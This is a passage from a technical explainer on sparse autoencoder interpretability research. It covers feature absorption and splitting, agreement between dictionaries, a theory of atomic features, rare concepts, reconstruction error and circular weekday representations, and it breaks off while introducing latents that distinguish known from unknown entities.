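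These figures are for spelling, which may be an extreme case because every word has a first letter and the rule has no exceptions. But absorption also occurs outside spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

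### Training several sizes at once

Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption by changing the loss. In a *Matryoshka* SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, the latents have a fixed order, and several groups taken from the front of the list must each rebuild the activation without the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m)} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. For Gemma, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If the first 2,048 latents include one for "starts with L" but none for "lion", the "starts with L" latent has to fire on "lion", because the smallest group has no other way to represent the letter.

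At 40 active latents, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and one latent per letter was enough. The drawbacks were modest. The dictionary explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Automatic labels were about as good as those for BatchTopK.

Theoretical work in *HiPACE* (2026) describes the trade-off as a threshold on the penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent. Suppose an input contains $k$ narrow concepts from one family. Each contributes the family's shared direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$, and all these parts are at right angles. The options are:

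| Active latents | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general latent only | $k\alpha^2$ | $\lambda$ | $\lambda + k\alpha^2$ |
| $k$ narrow latents, each including the shared direction | 0 | $k\lambda$ | $k\lambda$ |
| The general latent and $k$ separate parts | 0 | $(k+1)\lambda$ | $(k+1)\lambda$ |

The third option is the one a person would want, but it always has a higher loss than the second. An ordinary SAE therefore uses the narrow latents when $\lambda$ is below $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, and otherwise only the general one. A Matryoshka SAE already has the general latent, so it adds a narrow latent only if that reduces the reconstruction error by more than the latent's penalty, which happens when $\lambda < \alpha^2$. This threshold is lower, so at some penalties a Matryoshka dictionary will lose detail that an ordinary one would keep. The argument assumes that training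 aligns the first latent with the general concept, which *HiPACE* states requires a further condition on the data or the optimisation.

Other designs build the hierarchy into the dictionary more directly. One of them, *Tree SAE* (2026), uses the first-letter test for splitting and absorption, and adds a check for latents that mix several concepts. For each dictionary direction, this check takes the highest cosine similarity with any other direction, then averages these values across the dictionary. A high average suggests that many latents contain the same information.

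### Moving latents between dictionaries

Apart from absorption and splitting, a dictionary may miss some concepts or contain entries that could be broken into simpler ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested for both problems in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mainly with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small.

To test whether a dictionary was complete, they used *stitching*, which means moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. They compared each latent in the larger dictionary with the most similar direction in the smaller one, and called it *novel* if the cosine similarity was below 0.7. Adding a novel latent usually lowered the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error, so it supplied missing information. Adding a latent with a close counterpart tended to raise the error, because the same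 information was then counted twice. Replacing the counterparts with these latents reduced the error on average.

Researchers compared a dictionary of 1,536 latents with one of 768 and found 657 novel latents in the larger one. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". Where this latent fired, the smaller dictionary's squared error was 0.77 higher than the larger one's, compared with 0.48 higher where it did not. So part of a small dictionary's error comes from concepts it lacks altogether. The researchers then moved in steps from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the others, and each dictionary along the way lacked something that the next one had.

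To find out whether latents are made of simpler parts, the team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The pieces for rugby included sports, Ireland and words that start with R. The team then gave GPT-4o-mini only the labels of a latent's pieces and asked it to pick the latent's own label out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

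Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large dictionaries are often compounds. In their example, a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents would be enough, but the penalty favours nine combinations such as "blue square", as it favoured "red car" in the earlier example. The pieces of the compound latents in large dictionaries also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries about as large as the set of pieces.

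This is good evidence that the Einstein direction overlaps with more general ones, but the overlap has at least two explanations. GPT-2 may build its representation of Einstein out of general features and have nothing more specific, or it may have a separate Einstein feature and the SAE's latent has absorbed the general ones too. The piece for words that start with E looks like absorption, because latent 1085 had absorbed "starts with S" in the same way. The pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the rest could include whatever is specific to Einstein.

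### A different random start

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize total similarity, once comparing encoder rows and once comparing dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

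Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for an MLP in Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. The proportion of latents found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine for the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the latents in each still appeared in no other.

Some unshared latents had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its partner in the other dictionary fired on single characters inside longer words. On average, though, latents that recurred in more dictionaries had better labels, so recurrence is some evidence of quality.

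The overlap between dictionaries grew with longer training and shrank as dictionaries got wider or had more active latents. Absorption gets worse when *fewer* latents are active, so Paulo and Belrose doubt that it explains most of the disagreement. Dictionaries trained with an L1 sparsity penalty also overlapped more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide the activation space, not as a list of the features the model uses.

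Their results show that one dictionary doesn't list all of a model's features. But low overlap between dictionaries doesn't mean their latents are wrong. If a model had several million features and each dictionary had room for 131,000, two dictionaries could both contain only real features and still have few in common.

### A theory of atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn this possibility into a mathematical theory. The three also co-wrote the position paper that defends SAEs as tools for discovery. Their October 2026 paper starts from one postulate, a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis:

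$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's vector for a text $x$. The matrix $A$ has $M$ columns, the *atomic* directions, and $z(x)$ lists their strengths. The strengths are never negative, and at most $K$ are above zero for any text. The postulate also requires a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that $\lVert Av \rVert \geq \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. Two lists with at most $K$ non-zero strengths each differ in at most $2K$ entries, so this condition guarantees that different lists never produce the same vector.

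By the first theorem, the atoms are unique if they occur in every combination of $K$ and their strengths vary freely. Any dictionary that describes all the vectors exactly must then sometimes use at least $K$ items at once, or at least $2K$ if it has fewer than $M$ items in total. If it has $M$ items and never uses more than $K$ at once, it is the same dictionary, possibly in a different order.

This result depends largely on the concepts' strengths varying independently. A "blue square" latent adds blue and square in a fixed ratio, so it cannot represent an input that is strongly blue and only faintly square. The "red car" latent incurred a smaller sparsity penalty than separate latents would have, because its two concepts always appeared in the same proportions.

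Real SAEs are probably too small to hold all the atoms, and their reconstructions are not exact. The second theorem, the *recovery principle*, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of training texts in which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms outside the $m$ most common. Then a dictionary of $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test. A wider dictionary should therefore keep the common atoms that a narrower one found, and add rarer ones. The theorem assumes that the SAE has the right number of active latents, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that any two atoms sometimes occur apart.

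The theorems have computer-checked proofs, but they guarantee little in practice. If the $i$-th most common atom occurs with frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of atoms certain to be recovered grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of latents in the dictionary. Ignoring the constant factor, that is 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. SAEs recovered a far larger share in simulations.

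### Parents and children in the theory

"Lion" never occurs without "starts with L", so the two break the assumption that any two atoms sometimes occur apart. A third theorem handles families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active at a time. It says that a large enough dictionary will contain a latent that fires whenever the parent is present, as well as one for each child. It does not promise the right directions, because for any $\lambda \geq 0$

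$$z_p\,a_p + z_c\,a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

where $p$ stands for the parent and $c$ for the child. The two sides give the same vector, and their latents fire on the same inputs, but the child's direction differs. For such families, data can identify when a latent should fire but not exactly which way it should point.

If $\lambda$ is negative, the same equation describes absorption. The parent's strength becomes $z_p - \delta z_c$, which can drop to zero even when the parent is present. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a child is sometimes stronger than its parent, because the subtraction would then require the parent's strength to be negative. This assumption may not hold in language models. Even where strengths vary, an SAE that tolerates a small error can absorb part of the parent, as in the artificial data where the general latent fired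 at only 0.22.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models that each turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts, with 32 active latents in the smallest dictionary and 128 in the largest.

According to the theory, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73% of latent directions for the Gemini model and 69% for the other model had a match in all five larger dictionaries, with a cosine of at least 0.7. When the team compared latents by when they fire instead of by direction, 60% and 66% had matches. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle implies.

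Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share latents. In pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 latents each, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. With principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation without requiring sparsity, at most 15% matched, and usually almost none did. This comparison tests whether the data sets were so alike that any method would find the same directions in both.

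The most surprising prediction is that a general latent lost through splitting should come back in a still larger dictionary. The team measured this for prefixes, places and biological species. Averaged over each level of each hierarchy, latents matched the known categories best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For the Gemini model and the prefix "a", the latent for the whole group fired on these shares of inputs:

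| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had their own latent, and each latent's direction also contained some of "a". The largest dictionary had both the narrow latents and an almost complete general latent for "a".

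However, the dip disappeared when the team gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, so width is not the main reason for this recovery. The team suggests that splitting may come mostly from allowing too few active latents. This also fits with absorption, because an SAE gains less from merging "lion" with "starts with L" when both latents can be active.

Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions in small dictionaries *molecules*. For example, one latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the 131,072-latent dictionary has a separate latent for each. On this view, the close directions around San Francisco in Claude's dictionaries are also molecules, because they share a common part. A weaker sparsity penalty should then separate them. Results from the embedding models give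 some support for this. Among the latents for prefixes that begin with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the largest. But the team uses the latents of its largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, so these comparisons can't show that those latents are indivisible.

### How far the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies counted different things. The 70% is the share of a small dictionary that reappears in larger ones, while the 30% is the share of a large dictionary that another large one reproduces. If dictionaries agree on common features and differ on rare ones, we should expect both figures, and the overlap should fall with width, as Paulo and Belrose found. The 26–59% for different training texts is not far from Paulo and Belrose's 42% for different random starts, although their test was stricter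 because encoder rows had to match too. The novel latents of Leask and colleagues also fit the recovery principle, which predicts that a wider dictionary will add features.

Some evidence fits the theory less well. Paulo and Belrose found many latents that fired often but appeared in only one dictionary, although under the theory, dictionaries should agree on whatever is most common. They also found less agreement when more latents were active, whereas Peng and colleagues attribute several problems to having too few active latents.

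Allowing more active latents did not simply repair the first-letter latents in Gemma either. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, first-letter latents in dictionaries with few active latents missed many words but were rarely wrong when they fired. In dictionaries with many active latents, they missed few words but were often wrong when they fired. Their artificial test with BatchTopK is less of a problem for the theory, because the SAE was allowed an average of two active latents, slightly fewer than the average of 2.14 active features implied by the firing rates they chose.

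The question remains unsettled mainly because the favourable tests all used embedding models. An embedding summarises a text's content, while the residual stream of a language model also carries spelling, grammar and intermediate results that help to predict the next word. A set of atoms might describe embeddings well but the residual stream badly. The theory also assumes that atoms exist, which the circle of weekdays puts in doubt. Peng and colleagues answer that features that tend to occur together can produce such shapes, and they recover similar structure for dates and colours from small sets of latents.

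Finding the same latents in two dictionaries also would not show that the model uses them, since the dictionaries can agree merely because the texts fall into natural groups. Testing whether the model uses them still requires a deletion like the one for "short".

Peng and colleagues leave as a next step the experiment that would settle the disagreement about the residual stream. If the theory is right, a latent for "starts with S" should eventually fire on "short" again as Gemma's dictionaries get wider, with the number of active latents chosen to suit. If it does not fire on "short" at any setting, the theory does not describe what SAEs learn from Gemma.

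## What a dictionary leaves out

Splitting and absorption change how a dictionary divides the concepts it covers, but a dictionary also leaves things out. Rare concepts may get no latent, an SAE never fully reconstructs an activation, and some structure, such as the circular arrangement of the days of the week, isn't captured by single directions. More latents would close some of these gaps, but not all.

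### The London boroughs and other rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues wanted to know how fully their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet cover a family of concepts, such as the world's major cities. Their test has three steps:

1. Give Claude a prompt that ends with the name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which latents fire on the last token.
2. Take the five latents that fire most strongly and have Claude write a label for each.
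3. Have a person judge whether any of the labels presents the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to.

The judging was fairly strict. A label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, but it would barely pass with "especially" instead of "such as".

Claude could list every London borough when asked and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet even in the largest dictionary, the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the test misses any latent that ranks sixth or lower or has a poor label.

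How often people write about a concept largely determines whether it gets a latent. The team took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurs in text like that used to train the SAEs. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below

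$$p = \frac{1}{\text{number of alive latents}}$$

where an alive latent is one that ever fires. The largest dictionary had about 12 million of these, so the even chance comes at about one mention in 12 million tokens, or 83 in a billion. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion alive latents. If 65% of latents died, as in that dictionary, this would take nearly 3 billion latents in total. The training text would have to grow as well. If a latent needed to see its concept 1,000 times, a concept at the 12-million threshold would require 12 billion tokens of text, and the once-in-a-billion concept a trillion.

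Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple model that would produce such a rule. In the model, every feature is either absent or present at strength 1. Each time a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the loss through squared error if it has no latent, and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. A latent for a feature of frequency $p$ therefore lowers the average loss by $p(1-\lambda)$, so the best use of $N$ latents is to cover the $N$ most common features. Many kinds of text data follow Zipf's law, in which the $n$-th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If features follow the same pattern, the cut-off would fall in proportion to $1/N$. The recovery principle, which concerns atoms instead of named concepts, also implies that wider dictionaries reach rarer atoms.

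A combination of latents can represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. If both are active, the text is about New York City, although a search of the labels for "New York City" would find nothing. Ten independent yes-or-no properties can distinguish 1,024 cases, and Claude's dictionaries can have up to 300 latents active on a typical token. The information may also be in the reconstruction error, which the latents don't capture. Before concluding that an activation doesn't encode a borough, a researcher should at least try a probe on the whole activation.

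### Dictionaries for one subject

Training a billion latents to capture a few rare concepts takes a lot of compute. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to use less by continuing to train an existing SAE on text about one subject. For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and searched a large web corpus for passages with similar meaning. They used the resulting 13.9 million tokens to fine-tune a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B.

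To measure coverage, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent's dictionary direction promotes most, and counted a token as covered if it appeared on any list. The specialised dictionary covered many more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the same dictionary fine-tuned on general web text. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept had to be frequent in the SAE's training data or in Claude's for the dictionary to include it, because both had learned from similar text. Muhamed and colleagues changed only the SAE's training text, not the language model, so the SAE's own data must matter. However, promoting a token is not the same as representing a physics concept, so the test is rather indirect.

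They also changed the loss to give more weight to the activations that the SAE rebuilds worst. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the ordinary loss on activation $i$ in a batch of $N$, the *tilted* loss is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

Suppose three activations have a loss of 1 and a fourth, from a rare word, has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 2. The tilted loss is about 3.7 for $t = 1$ and approaches 5 as $t$ grows, so training gives more weight to the rare word's error even when the common words have low losses. In a small model trained on children's stories, this reduced the largest errors and slightly raised the average error. On physics text, the tilted loss covered still more of the rare tokens, and the labels better predicted when latents would fire. But it tended to produce broader latents, which are more useful for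 detecting that something rare is present than for making a precise edit.

Muhamed and colleagues then used specialised dictionaries to correct a classifier. It read activations of the small model Pythia 70M to tell professors from nurses, but its training biographies included only male professors and female nurses, so it could learn gender instead of profession. They deleted the latents that contributed most to this mistake and measured accuracy on the worst-served of the four groups, such as male nurses:

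| Dictionary | After deleting latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its width | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| The same small dictionary, specialised | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Without any deletions, the figure was 24.4%. Specialising mattered most for the small dictionary, from which the team had removed many latents to imitate missing concepts. With a full-size dictionary, retraining the classifier erased almost all of the advantage. Gender is also not a rare concept, so the result is weaker evidence about rare concepts than the physics test is. The method relies on example texts, so someone has to suspect what is missing before looking for it.

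### What is in the reconstruction error

Interpretability researchers use "dark matter" to mean either the rare concepts missing from a dictionary or the SAE's reconstruction error. Even in the second sense, the term covers two measurements that are not comparable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that some studies report the share of variance that the SAE fails to explain, while others report how much of a traced computation passes through the error.

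Part of the error comes from features that have no latent, and this part should be easy to predict. Suppose the dictionary lacks a feature with direction $\phi$, of length one, and strength $\alpha$. If other features interfere little, then $\alpha \approx \phi^\top x$, and the missing piece of the activation is

$$\alpha\,\phi \approx \phi\,\phi^\top x$$

A missing feature's contribution to the reconstruction error is a fixed matrix multiplied by the activation. The same holds for the sum of many missing features, so a linear map should be able to predict their combined contribution.

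Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the best linear map from an activation $x$ to the SAE's error $e$, $e \approx Bx$, for dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted it on about 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. Depending on the dictionary, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The SAE's reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but this alone does not explain the result. If it did, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, and the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

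The size of the error was more predictable than its direction. A linear probe on the activation explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Tokens that a small dictionary rebuilt badly were mostly ones that larger dictionaries also rebuilt badly. So the error is far from random noise, and researchers can learn something about a large dictionary's weak points from a small one, which takes less compute to train.

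To see what a linear map could not account for, Engels and colleagues added its prediction to the reconstruction and measured the share of the activation's variance that was still unexplained:

$$u = 1 - R^2(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx)$$

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, $u$ stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries got wider, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. The total error shrank only because its linearly predictable part shrank. Allowing more active latents reduced $u$. At some other layers, $u$ also fell somewhat with width, although there were few dictionaries to compare.

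It is unclear what this nonlinear part consists of. A poor encoder could produce it. For instance, a latent that does not activate when a concept is below some threshold leaves an error that depends on whether the concept crosses the threshold, and no linear map can express that. Engels and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latents for each activation. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but $u$ hardly changed, so the encoder is probably not the main cause.

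They also trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error separately. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automatic labelling. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer features not yet captured by a latent, but the differences are small. Some of the nonlinear part originates earlier in the model. The outputs of SAEs on the preceding attention layer, MLP and residual stream could each predict between 4% and 14% of it.

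### What the error costs the model's predictions

An error matters more if the model needs what is in it. The usual test passes the reconstruction on to the later layers and measures the *cross-entropy*, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. *SharedSAE* (2026) states the result as a share recovered:

$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{mean}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{rebuilt}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{mean}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

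Here $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{mean}}$ is the cross-entropy when the average activation replaces every activation. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the predictions as good as before, and 0 means it does no better than the average activation.

The score can be high even when the reconstructions make the model's predictions substantially worse, because replacing every activation with the average makes them far worse still. Suppose the cross-entropy is 2.0 with the original activations, 2.4 with the reconstructions and 10 with the average. The score is then 95%, but the increase of 0.4 means that the model's typical probability for the right token has fallen by a third, since $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$.

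Engels and colleagues used a variant of this test on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to find out which part of the error harms the model's predictions. They added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, and each restored the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear part therefore contains information that affects what the model writes next, and someone who reads only the latents misses it.

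Researchers once suspected that reconstruction errors were unusually harmful. Engels and colleagues recount an experiment in which these errors worsened a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size did. Later work found that this gap disappears if the random changes point along the difference between two real activations. A model is more sensitive to changes in the directions along which its activations normally vary, and reconstruction errors seem no worse than other changes of that kind.

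### Circles for weekdays and months

A sparse autoencoder may capture some features only partly because they are not single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would split into independent parts, and breeds of dog would split into parts that never occur together, but points on a circle would not split in either way.

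"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used SAEs to search for multi-dimensional features that can't be broken down into simpler ones. The researchers grouped latents with similar dictionary directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes the points formed. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. These three ranked 9th, 15th and 28th of 1,000 groups on measures of irreducibility. The researchers found few others they could interpret, and didn't know whether such features are uncommon or their search was too weak.

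The circles also affect what a model answers. In prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Engels, Michaud and colleagues moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. But having the circles doesn't guarantee that a model can do the arithmetic, since GPT-2 has them too and solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, while Mistral solved 31.

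*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds days and months using ordinary addition, rather than by turning the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the team copied the part of the activation that holds the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied in the opposite direction, from a month question into a sum, the model gave the predicted number or that number plus 100 (such as 14 or 114) in over 60% of cases.

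The model does the addition in layer 18, at the last position in the prompt, but a circle for the answer doesn't reliably appear there until layers 22 to 25. Both findings can be true because the circle at "August" gives later layers the month in the question, but its shape doesn't show how the model calculates with that month.

### Seven points or a ring

A circle of days of the week could be just seven points, or a continuous ring on which positions between Monday and Tuesday also have meaning. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found some evidence for a ring. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" was shifted slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

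*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. When the model was asked to predict the hour at which a train leaves, moving the activation halfway towards the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along the direction that separates late times from early ones, which lies outside the plane of the circle, changed it by one to two hours.

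The activations didn't fill the gaps between days when the prompt left the day uncertain, either. When a prompt mentioned two possible days, the activation moved inwards along the line for one of them, not around the circle towards the other. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the context mostly shifted the activations for all seven days in the same way. After the team subtracted that common shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

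Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle at layer 2 and found that the model's later activations and output changed in steps, slowly near each day and rapidly in between. An earlier study found smooth changes, but it moved activations close to the output, where fewer layers remain to turn an in-between value into a definite day. The evidence that the model represents the days as seven separate points is good, though it may not apply to concepts that vary continuously, such as colour or temperature.

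### Two ways to cover a curve

A dictionary needs only seven latents to represent seven separate points, but there is no natural number of latents for a continuous curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent a curved set of points, called a manifold. It can use a small fixed group of latents that together span the whole set, or it can cover the set piece by piece with latents that each fire in one region.

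Take a circle of radius 1 with its centre at (2, 2). Two latents with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild every point on it exactly, with strengths

$$f_1 = 2 + \cos\theta, \qquad f_2 = 2 + \sin\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the position on the circle. Both latents are active at every point, so neither stands for any particular day or month, and a label written from the strongest examples of one would be misleading. This is *global capture*.

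*Tiling* gives the opposite result. The decoder bias supplies the centre, and eight latents point to evenly spaced places on the circle, with only the nearest one firing. Each latent has a clear meaning, but the reconstruction misses about 5% of the variance. With 24 latents it misses 0.6%, and adding more can make the error arbitrarily small. This is why *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that curvature alone does not show that some error must remain. If the model uses only seven points on the circle, seven latents that point to them leave no error.

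Tiling could also explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries trained from different random starts. A dictionary can divide a continuous circle into pieces starting at any point, so two dictionaries may share no latents for the circle and still reconstruct it equally well.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested their framework on artificial activations built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. TopK dictionaries came closest to global capture with about four active latents. With fewer, the SAE broke the shapes into pieces. With many more, the researchers saw what they call *dilution*, in which overlapping latents fired together and no small group was enough to rebuild the shape.

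They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tested how well a limited number of latents could reconstruct known curved sets, such as those for years, colours and temperatures. Accuracy levelled off only when the number of latents was much larger than the number of dimensions the set occupies, so all five types were in the diluted state on average. For the set of years, most dictionaries had some latents that fired on a particular last digit and others that encoded the decade. For weekdays, different latents responded to different days, which would also be expected of a set with only seven points. Every dictionary had at least 64 active latents, so the dilution may partly result from a high limit on how many could be active.

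When several latents share one concept, a reader has to find the whole group. Bhalla and colleagues record for each latent whether it fires ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = -1$) and fit a model from physics, the Ising model:

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i\,s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to fire together, as in global capture, and negative if they tend to exclude each other, as pieces of a tiled curve do. Latents linked by a strong $J_{ij}$ of either sign form a group.

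In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, these links separated the three groups well. So did a simple measure of how often latents fire together, but the similarity of dictionary directions did not. Engels, Michaud and colleagues had grouped latents by that similarity, which may be one reason they found so few curved features. The Ising method also revealed a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a measurement is in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

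### When more latents help

Rare concepts and curved features can compete for latents. Suppose a continuous circle occurs in one token in 1,000. Dividing it among 24 latents instead of 8 reduces the squared error by 0.044 each time it occurs, or an average of $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ per token for each of the 16 extra latents. A latent for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens, at the same strength, can reduce the average error by at most $10^{-6}$ per token. The error would therefore be lower if training divided the circle more finely and left the rare concept out.

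Michaud and colleagues worked out when pieces of common curved features take up a growing share of the latents as a dictionary grows. In their model, the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the error on a curved feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents share it. The share grows if $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

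They couldn't establish whether this happens in real language models. In their experiments on artificial shapes, the SAEs stopped adding pieces early if the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in their angle. GPT-2's weekday activations vary in this way, which is some evidence against the worst case. The frequency rule is further evidence. If pieces of curves had taken up a growing share of Claude's larger dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of getting a latent should have fallen more slowly than the number of alive latents rose. It fell about as fast.

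A wider dictionary should therefore add rarer concepts and shrink the linearly predictable part of the error, though learning concepts as rare as one in a billion tokens would take a great deal of compute. It barely reduces the nonlinear part in Gemma's middle layers unless more latents are also allowed to be active. Engels, Smith and Tegmark suggest trying penalties other than sparsity to reduce that part. They take the linearly predictable part as a hint that SAEs may fail to learn some entire subspaces, and suggest adding a small channel that is always active to capture them.

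Curved features need a remedy other than more latents, which can make the reconstruction more accurate while splitting one concept across more entries. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attributes this to the standard loss, which favours using more directions within a feature's subspace than are needed to span it. It argues for learning whole subspaces, so that a circle could be one entry in the dictionary.

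## What dictionaries show about whether a model recognises what it is asked about

A chat model asked where an obscure basketball player was born may give the right city, invent one, or decline to answer. To decline at the right times, it must internally represent names it has facts about differently from names it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this difference in Google's dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. They found some latents that fire on unfamiliar names and others that fire on familiar ones, whether the name belongs to a player, a film, a city or a song.

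### Latents for known and unknown names

The team took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 fill in attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. An entity counted as *known* if the model got at least two attributes right and as *unknown* if it got them all wrong. The team dropped entities with exactly one right answer.

They then recorded which latents fired on the last token of each name. Let $f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}$ be the share of unknown entities of type $t$ on which latent $j$ fires, and $f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}$ the share of known ones. The *separation score* for unknown entities is

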